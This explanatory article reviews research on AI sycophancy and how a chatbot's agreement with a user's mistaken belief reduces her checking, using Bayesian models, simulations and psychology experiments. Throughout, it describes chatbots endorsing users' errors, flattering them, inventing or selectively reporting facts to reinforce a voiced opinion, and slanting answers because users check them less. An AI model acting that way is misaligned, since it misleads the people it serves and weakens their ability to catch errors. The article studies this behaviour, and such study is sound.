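# How an AI's agreement with a mistaken belief affects the user's own checking

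## What it means to check only when the AI disagrees

People who ask an AI chatbot a question usually have some idea of the answer already, and they naturally use it to decide how closely to check the reply. They accept an answer that fits and take a second look at one that surprises them, perhaps using a search engine or a spreadsheet. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) study this habit of checking only on disagreement, which they call "surprise-based verification". The habit saves a lot of effort, and it is sound as long as the chatbot's agreement is independent, meaning that it would have given the same answer without knowing what the user thought. But if the answer has drifted towards an opinion the user revealed in the question, the agreement is very weak evidence that the answer is right, and the user won't check the mistakes they share with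 the chatbot.

Researchers call this drift sycophancy, and they have written about it a great deal since large language models (the systems that generate text in products like ChatGPT and Claude) came into wide use. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers on it and surveyed 106 experts. Of these experts, 94.3% agreed that it is a significant problem in current systems, though they disagreed a good deal about which behaviours count as sycophancy. The usual explanation is that developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to rate an answer higher when it agrees with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because it was too sycophantic (recounted in *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025).

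### One case, run twice

Suppose an analyst at an online shop has to explain why sales fell by a fifth from February to March. A software update on 4 March broke the payment page on some phones, and orders fell that same day. The analyst is mistakenly sure that the cause was a price rise on 15 March, eleven days later. The daily order log clearly shows that orders fell before the price rise, and it would take her five minutes to open. So far she has looked only at the monthly totals, which cannot separate the two events.

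She tells a chatbot that sales fell because of the price rise and asks for help with a note to management about winning customers back. The chatbot replies that this makes sense, since shoppers are sensitive to price, and drafts a note proposing a discount for lapsed customers. She fixes a sentence or two and sends it. She doesn't open the log, because nothing in the reply gave her a reason to, and the payment page stays broken into April.

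In a second version of this example, the same analyst holds the same belief and sends the same message. This time the AI replies that price may have played a part, but that monthly totals cannot show whether the price change or the fall in orders came first. It asks whether orders began to fall before or after 15 March. She is a little annoyed and opens the log, partly to prove herself right, and sees that orders began to fall on the 4th.

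The second chatbot did not have the answer either; it had never seen the log. Its reply merely left her premise open, and she did the rest. (She could also have shrugged the question off, so the better ending is not guaranteed. And had she been right about the price rise, the same question would have cost her five minutes.)

Cheng and Reshidi illustrate the same pattern with two sample exchanges about intermittent fasting. A user who hints that it works reads that the evidence is encouraging, and a user who hints that it is a fad reads that scepticism is right. If they check only when the AI disagrees, neither user would check, although the two summaries can hardly both be fair. In a study closer to the analyst's situation, Bo and colleagues had 24 students repair faulty machine-learning code, once with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and once with a chatbot that corrected them.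 Asked afterwards, 71% said they had noticed no difference between the two.

### The terms, applied to the analyst

Checking means any attempt to test an answer against something other than the model's own output, such as opening the log, redoing a calculation, finding a source or looking at the evidence again. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure does not count. In a US survey of 1,503 people by Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, respondents described checks such as comparing a result with other online resources.

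Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to the user's views or wishes at the expense of accuracy. The form that matters here is sycophantic agreement, in which the model endorses or builds on a mistaken belief that the user has expressed. A model can build on a belief without explicitly endorsing it. The first chatbot could have left out "this makes sense", gone straight to the discount plan, and had much the same effect on the analyst. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) call this implicit agreement premise endorsement. Researchers have studied it much less than open agreement. Of the papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with models openly siding with a user's error on a checkable matter, and only 11 dealt with models that carry on without correcting it.

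Li and colleagues also offer a test for distinguishing sycophancy from politeness. The user has to give a cue, the reply has to move towards it, and that move has to reduce the reply's accuracy, scrutiny or completeness. In the analyst's case, the cue is the cause she stated, the move is the draft that treats price as settled, and the loss is the missing question about dates. A reply that sympathised with her over a bad month and then asked about the dates would not be sycophantic.

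None of this depends on the model trying to please the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told four recent models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers toward it by about the same amount in both conditions. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models give too much weight to assertions in the prompt, including those from sources other than the user.

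Confirmation bias, by contrast, is the analyst's own tendency to seek, read or weigh evidence in ways that favour what she already believes. If she accepts the reply unchecked because it suits her, she would probably have accepted a colleague's agreement in the same way. Automation bias means using an automated aid's output as a substitute for one's own search and judgment. It doesn't require a prior belief, since she could have had no theory about March, asked the chatbot for one and forwarded it. Either bias can result in overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, whatever the cause. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) uses the word this way and pairs it with underreliance, the rejection of output that is right.

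Small changes to the story show how overreliance and automation bias differ from confirmation bias. Suppose the price rise really was to blame, but the chatbot wrongly told her otherwise and she gave in. That is overreliance and probably automation bias, but if anything the reverse of confirmation bias. If the chatbot had instead brought up the dates and she had ignored it, confirmation bias may well have been at work, without any overreliance. In the original story, both biases discourage her from opening the log, so we can't tell which one was responsible just from the fact that she left it closed.

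*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that a perfectly rational reasoner will grow more certain of a wrong hypothesis if an AI picks examples to fit that hypothesis and the reasoner takes them for an unbiased sample. An analyst can therefore become more confident in a mistaken belief even if her only error is her assumption about why the chatbot agreed with her.

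### Invented facts, flattery and honest mistakes

Suppose the chatbot had told the analyst that a rival shop began a big sale on 3 March, when no such sale took place. Researchers call an invented fact like this a hallucination. Batista and Griffiths distinguish hallucination, which introduces a falsehood, from sycophancy, which reinforces a belief the user already has. Even if the analyst checks only when the chatbot disagrees with her, there is some chance she would check the sale, because it would be news to her. A chatbot can also do both at once, for example by inventing a statistic about price sensitivity that supports her theory. She would be less likely to question a fabrication that suited her.

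Flattery is about the person, so a model can say "What a sharp reading of the figures" whether it then accepts the user's premise or questions it. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a growing distinction between "substantive" sycophancy, in which the model's judgment shifts, and "social" sycophancy, such as praise and validation, in which it need not. Some evidence from inside models supports this distinction. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used simple claims, such as a user's belief that 18 − 12 is 5. They found that agreement with false claims, agreement with true ones, and praise correspond to distinct directions in a model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. Strengthening or weakening one of the three left the others nearly unchanged. A developer could therefore train a model to flatter users less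 without reducing its agreement with their mistakes.

Sycophancy is hardest to distinguish from agreement that occurs because the model makes the same mistake independently. If someone with no theory asks the same chatbot why sales might fall in a month with a price rise, and it answers only "the price rise", then its agreement with the analyst was a plain error that her opinion did not cause. To exclude such cases, Vennemeyer and colleagues counted only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody had stated a belief. For the same reason, Shapira and colleagues define factual sycophancy as movement away from the answer the model would otherwise give. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) also considers the model's own uncertainty, since conforming without a firm answer may differ from abandoning a firm one.

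It can also be reasonable for a chatbot to move some way towards the user's view. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, starts from the premise that a user's statement may contain valid evidence. If the analyst had mentioned a survey in which lapsed customers blamed the new prices, a chatbot should move towards her view, even though she would still be wrong. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, regardless of whether the new answer turns out to be correct.

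All of these look the same to the analyst. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of pathologists working with AI, examines "false confirmation", in which the AI makes the same error the person first made. This can happen without sycophancy. The distinction still matters for remedies, because hiding her theory from the chatbot would protect the analyst against sycophantic agreement but not against a mistake the chatbot would make anyway.

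### Three claims that need separate evidence

The worry about the analyst breaks into three claims, each of which could be true or false on its own:

1. People check less after an AI agrees with them than after it disagrees.
2. Models agree with mistaken beliefs that users express.
3. Put together, these leave errors standing that the user would otherwise have caught.

Testing the claim about people calls for experiments that vary whether the AI agrees and record what the person does next, along with logs of real use. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, had 81 people diagnose written cases and then hear a scripted AI recommendation. Participants revised 45.7% of their diagnoses when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% when it agreed. They also took longer to decide after a contradiction, which suggests they thought more. But revising an answer is different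 from checking it, and someone who has just been told they are right has little to revise. The experiment did not measure whether anyone consulted an outside source.

Yazan and colleagues did log the web pages that 199 participants visited, and their result is evidence against the idea that people check only when the AI disagrees. Whether people verified a chatbot's answer depended mainly on the person, with some checking every time and others never. The questions were obscure, such as which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. Few participants can have held a firm view on them, so the study is a weak test of how agreement affects checking. But it does suggest that the analyst represents only some users. An agreeable chatbot would not reduce checking by someone who always opens the log, or by someone who never would have opened it.

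Researchers can test whether a model gives in to a mistaken belief without human subjects, by asking it the same question with and without the belief attached and counting how often the answer changes. The rates differ widely between models, but they don't measure whether anyone was misled. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) prompted one model to adopt four personas, whose accuracy on factual questions under repeated pushback ranged from 8.7% to 81.9%. Nearly 400 people then used these personas to discuss policy or improve an email, and the researchers found no significant difference in how often participants changed their opinions or in how good the final emails were. Opinions and email drafts offer few outright mistakes for a chatbot to endorse, so the result does little to refute the worry that agreement misleads users, but a prediction about these users based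 on the benchmark scores alone would have been wrong.

The combined claim is harder to test because of the words "would otherwise have caught". A proper test needs people who hold a mistaken belief, a chatbot that either endorses it or doesn't, a way for people to check it, and a record of both their checks and their remaining errors. Bo and colleagues come fairly close. Their students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the code's performance with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. But the corrective chatbot also told students what was wrong, so their poorer results with the agreeable one could reflect either checks they skipped or corrections they never received.

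Whether the chatbot's agreement reduced the analyst's checking depends on what she would have done without a chatbot. If she would have opened the log before writing to management, the agreement led her to skip a check. If she would have sent the note anyway, the agreeable chatbot left her no worse off, but she missed the help a better one could have given. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by comparing only an agreeable chatbot with a corrective one. They need a third group that works alone or with a chatbot that does not know the participants' views.

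Multiplying the other two claims together also doesn't establish the combined claim, because models might agree most readily on matters that users can't check, or users might check less only when little is at stake. Users' habit of checking only when the AI disagrees and the AI's sycophancy may also reinforce each other. In Cheng and Reshidi's theoretical model, a company wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised, and nothing rewards agreement directly. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company's best policy is to slant at least some answers towards what users already believe, because users check those answers less.

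## What agreement is worth as evidence

The chatbot's endorsement gave the analyst some reason to be more confident in her theory, but how much depends on how often it would also have endorsed the theory if she had been wrong. A colleague who agrees with everyone provides no information by agreeing, however clever he is. In a simple numerical model, checking only when the chatbot disagrees stops being worthwhile at a surprisingly low level of sycophancy.

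### A model of yes/no questions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a series of yes/no questions. She already has an answer in mind for each, and she is right with probability u. The chatbot, working alone, would be right with probability a, and its mistakes are independent of hers. When its answer differs from hers, it switches to hers with probability s. At s = 0 it always gives its own answer, and at s = 1 it always agrees with her.

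The chatbot can end up agreeing with a mistaken user in two ways. It may have made the same mistake itself, which happens with probability 1 − a (with only two possible answers, two wrong ones must coincide). Or it may have had the right answer and dropped it, with probability sa. The chance of agreement when she is wrong is therefore (1 − a) + sa. By the same reasoning, the chance of agreement when she is right is a + s(1 − a), where the second term covers the cases in which the chatbot gives up a wrong answer for her right one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

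P(user wrong | agreement) = (1 − u)[(1 − a) + sa] / {(1 − u)[(1 − a) + sa] + u[a + s(1 − a)]}

The diagnostic value of agreement is the ratio of the two chances of agreement, or how many times more often the chatbot agrees with a user who is right than with one who is wrong:

diagnostic value = [a + s(1 − a)] / [(1 − a) + sa]

Multiplying the odds that the user was right before she asked by this ratio gives the odds after the chatbot agrees. For example, a user who is right 70% of the time starts with odds of 7 to 3. If the chatbot would be right 90% of the time and answers independently, its agreement has a diagnostic value of 9 and raises her odds to 21 to 1, which leaves a 4.5% chance that she is wrong. If the chatbot instead agrees with her in half the cases where its own answer differs, the diagnostic value is only 1.7, and her odds rise to about 4 to 1.

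| Per 100 questions (u = 0.7, a = 0.9) | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot agrees with the user | 66 | 83 | 100 |
| Agreements in which both are wrong | 3 | 16.5 | 30 |
| Chance that the user is wrong, given agreement | 4.5% | 20% | 30% |
| Share of the user's mistakes that disagreement exposes | 90% | 45% | none |
| Diagnostic value of agreement | 9 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Chatbot's final answers that are right | 90 | 80 | 70 |

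A sycophantic chatbot disagrees less often than an independent one, but when it does disagree, its objection deserves as much attention. When the chatbot contradicts her, she is wrong 79% of the time both at s = 0 (27 of 34 cases) and at s = 0.5 (13.5 of 17), because sycophancy removes the same proportion of justified and unjustified contradictions.

### When skipping the check is sound

Whether a user should check also depends on how much harm an error does compared with the effort of checking. Suppose that an uncaught error is ten times as bad as having to make a check, and that a check always reveals the truth. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 10%. Before she asks the chatbot, a user who is wrong 30% of the time should check everything. Independent agreement lowers her chance of error to 4.5%, so she can reasonably skip the check. If the chatbot gives way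 in half of its disagreements with her (s = 0.5), its agreement lowers the chance only to 20%, and she should still check. The threshold is at about s = 0.15, so a chatbot that gives way in one disagreement out of six is already too sycophantic for her to skip the check whenever it agrees.

Over 100 questions, checking everything takes 100 checks. With an independent chatbot, checking only on disagreement takes 34 checks and leaves three errors. If each error counts as 10 checks, the total is 64. At s = 0.5, a user who checks only on disagreement makes half as many checks, 17, and probably feels that things are going well, but 16.5 errors remain and the total rises to 182.

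Whether she should check also depends on how often she is right. If she is right 95% of the time, she starts with a 5% risk of being wrong, and at these costs she needn't check even if the chatbot agrees with everything. She still loses the warnings that an independent chatbot would have given her about nine out of ten of her mistakes. The people most at risk are wrong often enough that they should check, but take the chatbot's agreement as a reason not to.

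If the user adopts the chatbot's answer whenever it contradicts her, she will be wrong in 21% of those cases. At s = 0.5, her risk of being wrong when it agrees with her is about the same. Above roughly s = 0.53, her risk is higher when it agrees, so it no longer makes sense for her to be more suspicious of surprising answers.

Even when the source is independent, surprise is not always a good reason to check. Cheng and Reshidi consider questions with numerical answers. A more accurate model relies less on prior expectations, so its answers tend to be farther from what the user expected. A surprising number is therefore more likely to have come from an accurate model, and it leaves the user with less uncertainty. In an appendix, they show that checking more as surprise grows is rational only if the stakes grow with surprise faster than the uncertainty shrinks. That could be true of an employee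 who is blamed for an error only when it led her to depart from the status quo.

### Why the worse tool can look better

A user who rarely checks gets little feedback on the chatbot's accuracy, so she may judge it by how often it agrees with her. By that standard it seems to improve as s rises, with agreement going from 66% to 83% to 100%, while its accuracy falls from 90% to 80% to 70%. At s = 1 she is rating her own answers, because the chatbot only repeats them.

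Agreement can be reasonable evidence of a chatbot's quality. Without sycophancy, a chatbot that guessed at random would agree with this user 50% of the time, one with 90% accuracy would agree 66% of the time, and a perfect one would agree 70% of the time. Cheng and Reshidi discuss a similar, older result by the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006). When a report only names one of two possibilities, a noisy source contradicts prior expectations more often than a perfectly informed one does, so agreement with those expectations is evidence of quality.

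But if a source's errors are unrelated to hers, it can agree with her at most 70% of the time, which is how often she is right, so an agreement rate of 83% should make her suspicious. To notice this, she would need a good idea of how often she is wrong, and someone who checks only on disagreement is unlikely to get one. In practice, agreement seems to make users more trusting. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophancy increased users' trust in AI and their reliance on it.

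### Growing surer without getting nearer the truth

The yes/no model covers only a single verdict, but chatbots also supply examples and arguments, often over many turns. Batista and Griffiths's proof about a perfectly rational user deals with this case.

Their user assigns a probability p(h) to each hypothesis h. She voices one hypothesis, v, and is more likely to voice a hypothesis the more probable she thinks it is. An unbiased chatbot ignores v and returns an example from the real world. As such examples accumulate, her belief concentrates on the hypothesis that best fits the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its example, d, from the world as it would be if v were true. She treats it as an ordinary piece of evidence, so her new belief in any hypothesis h is

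p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / Σ p(d | h′) p(h′)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. The proof takes the average of this new belief over everything she might have voiced and every example she might have received. The chance that she receives a particular example is

Σ p(d | v) p(v)

because the chatbot generates the example from whatever she voiced. This is the same sum as the one under the line in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel, leaving p(d | h) p(h). Adding that up over all possible examples gives back p(h), since the probabilities of all the examples under any one hypothesis add up to 1. On average, she believes exactly what she believed before.

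Individual users, however, do change their minds. Suppose 100 analysts each give the price rise a 30% chance of being to blame and the payment page, the true cause, a 70% chance. An example points to the price rise 80% of the time if price is to blame, and 20% of the time if it isn't. Thirty analysts voice the price theory and 70 the payment theory, and the chatbot gives each an example picked as if their theory were true. On average, 38 of them (24 from the first group and 14 from the second) see evidence for the price theory, and their belief in it rises to 63%. The other 62 see evidence against it, and their belief in it drops to about 10%. The average belief is still 30%. With an unbiased chatbot, it would have fallen to 20% after one example.

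As the examples continue, each analyst's belief moves towards one extreme or the other. Since the average belief can't change, about 30 of them end up nearly certain of the wrong theory and about 70 nearly certain of the right one, although the chatbot has told none of them anything about the shop. This can happen even if all the examples are true. In an experiment with a number puzzle, Batista and Griffiths found that people who received examples of this kind grew more confident.

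A chatbot that always draws on the user's own theory is an extreme case, much like s = 1. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulate a range of less extreme cases. They wanted to explain reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots.

Their simulated user starts at even odds on a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, she voices one of the two opinions, choosing each with the probability she currently gives it. The chatbot privately looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. With probability π it replies sycophantically, making whichever claim would most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent that claim. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts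 at random and reports it correctly. The user assumes that the chatbot always replies in this impartial way.

Each reply multiplies her odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, so a lead of twelve replies for the false answer takes her past 99% confidence in it. The researchers call this a catastrophic spiral, and they ran 10,000 conversations at each level of π. It happened very rarely with an impartial chatbot, significantly more often at π = 0.1, and in half of all conversations at π = 1. She is more likely to voice whichever opinion gets ahead early, and the chatbot then strengthens that opinion without favoring any particular answer.

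Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate π at 50% to 70% for current models. That may be too high here, because in the underlying test, which Batista and Griffiths also cite, 58.2% of cases counted as sycophantic but only 14.7% involved a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one.

To separate sycophancy from plain unreliability, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made random claims, regardless of the user's opinion, as often as the other chatbot replied sycophantically. It caused spirals too, but significantly fewer at every level of π above zero. The yes/no model gives a similar contrast. A chatbot with no sycophancy and 80% accuracy gets as many answers right as the one with a = 0.9 and s = 0.5. But when the non-sycophantic chatbot agrees with the user, the chance that the user is wrong is about 10%, compared with 20% for the sycophantic one. It also disagrees with 80%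 of the user's mistakes, while the sycophantic one disagrees with 45%.

Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first stopped the chatbot from inventing facts, so it could only choose which true fact to report. Spirals became less common but still increased with π, because the chatbot often has a true fact that supports the user's false opinion. When she voices that opinion, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two facts supports it, compared with 84% when she voices the true one.

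The other remedy is to warn the user. An informed user knows how the chatbot works and estimates its level of sycophancy during the conversation. She fared much better, though spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot for π between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, spirals declined because such heavy sycophancy is easy to detect. When the researchers combined the two remedies, the informed user did worse with a chatbot that selected true facts than with one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

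These remaining effects are necessarily small. A user who starts from even odds and has a correct picture of the chatbot can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in no more than about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. If it happened more often, her 99% would be too high and she would not be reasoning correctly. The researchers reply that even a very small increase matters when a billion people use the product. A larger limitation is that these ideal reasoners have only the chatbot's replies to go on and can't check anything, so the simulations show how far careful reasoning protects a user who does no checking of her own.

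### Correcting for a slant

Users who know that chatbots favour their existing views may be able to correct for it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) make this argument for numerical advice in an appendix to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. The chatbot forms an estimate and then shifts it by a certain amount towards the user's leaning, and a user who expects the shift subtracts it.

Suppose the analyst asks how many of the 20 percentage points of lost sales were due to the price rise. The chatbot's own estimate is 8, but it adds 5 because she favours the price theory, so she reads 13. When a colleague who suspects the payment page asks the same question, the chatbot subtracts 5, so the colleague reads 3. If both expect a slant of 5 towards their own view, both can correct for it and get back to 8, and the sycophancy does no harm. A slant of 2 or 7 would also be harmless if they expected it.

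More generally, advice of this kind changes the gap between two such people's decisions by

w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

where w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that they give to the advice. If the slant is what they expected, its size drops out, and the gap shrinks because both are moving towards the same estimate. If the chatbot is more sycophantic than they expected, they mistake the excess for evidence and converge less, or even move apart. The same applies to naive users, who underestimate the slant. Conlon and Schwardmann offer this as an explanation of their own experiment, in which slanted AI advice still brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together.

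The argument is sound only if the slant is predictable. If the slant changes from one reply to the next, subtracting the average slant still leaves an error, and a rational user will give the advice less weight. Cheng and Reshidi's theory implies that the slant would vary between topics, because it depends on how reliable the model is on each one, which the user doesn't know.

A bare yes is harder to correct for sycophancy than a number is. If sycophancy shifts every number by a known amount, the user can undo the shift and recover the chatbot's estimate. On a yes/no question, sycophancy turns some of the chatbot's disagreements into agreements that look just like the rest. At s = 0.5, the chatbot reached the user's answer by itself in 66 of every 83 agreements and dropped a different answer in the other 17. In 13.5 of those 17, the answer it dropped was right. A user who knows all this can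 work out that 20% of the agreements are wrong, but not which ones. She can lower her confidence, but she still has to check to find the mistakes. At s = 1, the reply would be the same whatever the chatbot had worked out, so the user could learn nothing from it.

Most real replies fall between a number and a bare yes. "That could be part of it" is weaker than "exactly right", and an experienced user might come to read lukewarm agreement as doubt. This is probably hard to learn, since most of the students in the experiment by Bo and colleagues could not tell the two chatbots apart.

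### A defence of scrutinising unwelcome evidence

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) that checking only when you meet disagreement needn't be closed-minded. He discusses experiments in which people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters murder read the same mixed set of studies and moved further apart. One possible explanation is dogmatism. Someone who believes in deterrence can reason that any evidence against it must be misleading, and so ignore it. Kelly considers this unreasonable, partly because a person's conclusion would then depend on which evidence she happened to meet first.

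But people in such experiments usually study contrary evidence harder rather than ignore it, and they often find real faults in it. Kelly illustrates the difference with Cebes, a character in Plato who doubts that the soul is immortal and hears Socrates argue that it is. Cebes would be dogmatic if he rejected the argument merely because he disbelieves its conclusion. But if his disbelief makes him examine the argument closely enough to find an equivocation, he rejects it because of the equivocation, which would be an equally good reason for someone who believed in immortality. Similarly, people look harder for other explanations of a finding they didn't expect, and if they think of a plausible one, they are right to give the finding less weight.

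Kelly treats how much time to spend on a piece of evidence as a practical question, and the answer can depend on whether one has a flight to catch. Scientists also divide their effort unevenly, and few people would call this irrational. They work hard on anomalies, observations that an accepted theory fails to explain, and spend little time on alternative explanations for what it already explains well. By this reasoning, the analyst does nothing wrong by saving her five minutes for the replies that surprise her.

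Kelly's defence is limited, however, because uneven scrutiny leaves a person with evidence that favours what she already believed, and once she knows this, she should become less confident. Kelly imagines knowing a man called Leopold only through an informant who passes on everything bad about him and withholds everything good. Someone with only this evidence could reasonably think badly of Leopold, but should revise that opinion after learning what the informant was doing.

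Both kinds of filter affect a user with a sycophantic chatbot, because the chatbot leaves out some of the evidence against her view and she goes easy on whatever supports it. This also weakens the comparison with science. Scientists can wait for anomalies because an experiment comes out the same way whatever they believe, but a sycophantic chatbot holds back some of the anomalies that would have prompted a check. In the yes/no model, the habit of waiting for anomalies catches 90% of the user's mistakes at s = 0 but only 45% at s = 0.5. Kelly asks people who learn of such a bias to lower their confidence. A user who thought that agreement left a 4.5% risk of error, and learns that it leaves 20%, therefore has a good reason to check.

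### Mistakes that user and chatbot share

In the yes/no model, the user's mistakes were unrelated to the chatbot's. If they tend to get the same questions wrong, agreement is weaker evidence even at s = 0. This is the "false confirmation" that the pathology study examined.

Suppose again that the user is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the chatbot on 90, and that the chatbot never adjusts an answer to suit her. This time, all ten of its mistakes fall among the 30 questions that she also gets wrong. The two now agree on 80 questions, and both are wrong on ten of them. The chance of error after agreement is 12.5% instead of 4.5%, and the diagnostic value is 3 instead of 9. The chatbot is as accurate as before and still free of sycophancy, but if an error is ten times as bad as having to check, she is no longer better off skipping the check.

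Shared mistakes can produce exactly the same pattern of agreement as sycophancy. A chatbot that never considers the user's view might be right on 95% of the questions she gets right but only 45% of those she gets wrong. It would then agree with her on 83 questions out of 100, and 20% of those agreements would be wrong, the same as for the sycophantic chatbot with a = 0.9 and s = 0.5. Someone who had only the replies and the correct answers could not tell the two chatbots apart. They would also need to know how each one answers when nobody has stated a view.

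Having more than two possible answers makes agreement better evidence only if mistakes are scattered. With five options, and wrong answers spread evenly over the other four, two independent sources will rarely make the same mistake, and agreement at s = 0 leaves a 1.2% chance of error. Sycophancy at s = 0.5 raises that to 19%. A popular misconception can also weaken the evidence, because it draws the user and the chatbot to the same wrong option. Chatbots learn from text that people wrote, so they have probably picked up some common misconceptions. Many people would come up with the analyst's theory if they saw only the monthly totals and the date of the price rise.

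Users may also be drawn to sources that share their blind spots. Cheng and Reshidi cite a study by the economists Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025) of people who judge a source's accuracy by how well it agrees with their own reasoning. If that reasoning is even slightly biased, they come to trust like-minded sources too much, although the sources in the main analysis do not act strategically to win that trust.

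## Psychology experiments on confirmation bias and automation bias

Confirmation bias and automation bias may have kept the analyst from opening the order log. Psychologists began studying both long before people could talk to chatbots. Most experiments on confirmation bias test how people weigh evidence about something they already believe, with no machine involved. In most automation bias experiments, a machine advises people who haven't formed an opinion yet. Neither kind quite covers the analyst's case, because she already had an opinion and the machine agreed with it.

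### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. They had to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

The rule was just that the numbers go up. Most students guessed something narrower, such as "numbers that go up in twos", tried a few sets like 8, 10, 12, heard that each one fitted the rule, and announced their guess. Only six of the 29 got the rule right at the first attempt, while 22 announced a wrong rule and one never announced anything. The six had tried eight sets each on average, compared with fewer than four for the 22, and had much more often tried sets that broke the pattern they had in mind.

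Wason's answers were always true, and they did not depend on what the students believed. But a yes to 8, 10, 12 could not separate "up in twos" from "up", because it was certain under both rules. Its diagnostic value was 1, the same as the agreement of a chatbot that always agrees. So even an honest and independent source can leave people confidently wrong, if they only ask it questions that their own theory and its rivals answer alike. (The number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used with an AI is a version of this task.)

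Being contradicted helped many of the students. Of the 13 who announced only one wrong rule, ten got it right on their next announcement. Others held on to their idea, and in just over half the cases, the next set a student proposed after a rejection still fitted the rejected rule. One student dropped "add two each time" and announced that the middle number was the average of the outer ones. When Wason rejected that, she announced that the third number was the second plus the gap between the first two, which is the same rule in other words. She gave up after 45 minutes.

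### When it makes sense to look for a yes

Many psychologists took the task as proof that people avoid evidence against their beliefs. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought this was too harsh. They thought the students were using a positive test strategy, which means testing a hypothesis on cases where it predicts a yes. A single no would have refuted "up in twos", but the students never got one from these tests because Wason had deliberately chosen a broader rule that included everything theirs covered.

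Klayman and Ha give the example of a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell a product and tests this by running some. If any visual advertising would work, every commercial succeeds, and the manufacturer never learns that magazine ads would work too. If only funny advertising works, a serious commercial will fail and reveal the mistake. If only prime-time commercials work, only running commercials can reveal the mistake, because advertising anywhere else fails, as the manufacturer predicted.

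People rarely know which of these situations they are in, but positive tests are often the better bet. Suppose that 100 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a theory picks out 100 people as the likely patients, of whom 60 really have it. That leaves 40 healthy people inside the predicted group and 40 patients outside it. (These two numbers are always equal when the predicted group is as large as the real one.) Examining someone inside the predicted group turns up a counterexample 40 times in 100. Examining someone outside it does so 40 times in 900, or about 4% of the time. More generally, if a share t of all cases have the property, and the theory picks out a share of the same size, then

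chance that a positive test refutes the theory / chance that a negative test does = (1 − t) / t

Positive tests are more likely than negative tests to find the error when the thing being tested for affects a minority. They fail in the 2-4-6 task because the students' rule covers far fewer sets of three numbers than the true rule does.

Klayman and Ha also describe a variant in which the experimenters labelled sets "DAX" if they fitted the rule and "MED" if they didn't. People solved this version much more often, although they used even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated MED as a second rule and ran positive tests on it too. People seem to find it easier to look for evidence for a rival theory than for evidence against their own.

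A positive test would have shown the analyst her mistake. Her theory predicts that orders began to fall on or after 15 March, and if she had looked for that fall in the log, she would have found that it began on 4 March. Asking the chatbot whether a price rise can reduce sales is more like proposing 8, 10, 12, since the answer is yes whichever theory is right. She ran no test that could have contradicted her theory, and how people choose tests explains only part of that. The rest depends on what makes people want to test something at all.

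### Harder scrutiny of unwelcome evidence

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, ran the best-known of the death-penalty experiments that Kelly discusses. They chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of capital punishment from 151 Stanford students. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, the students first saw a card with only the result, then a fuller account with criticisms, and rated the study on scales from −8 to 8.

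Both groups thought the study supporting their own side was better done and more convincing. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment with 118 people online, using the same wording, and got very similar ratings.

| How much higher participants rated the pro-deterrence study | Supporters | Opponents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality, Lord and colleagues | +3.1 | −1.8 |
| Quality, Guess and Coppock | +3.2 | −2.8 |
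| Persuasiveness, Lord and colleagues | +3.2 | −2.2 |
| Persuasiveness, Guess and Coppock | +4.1 | −2.2 |

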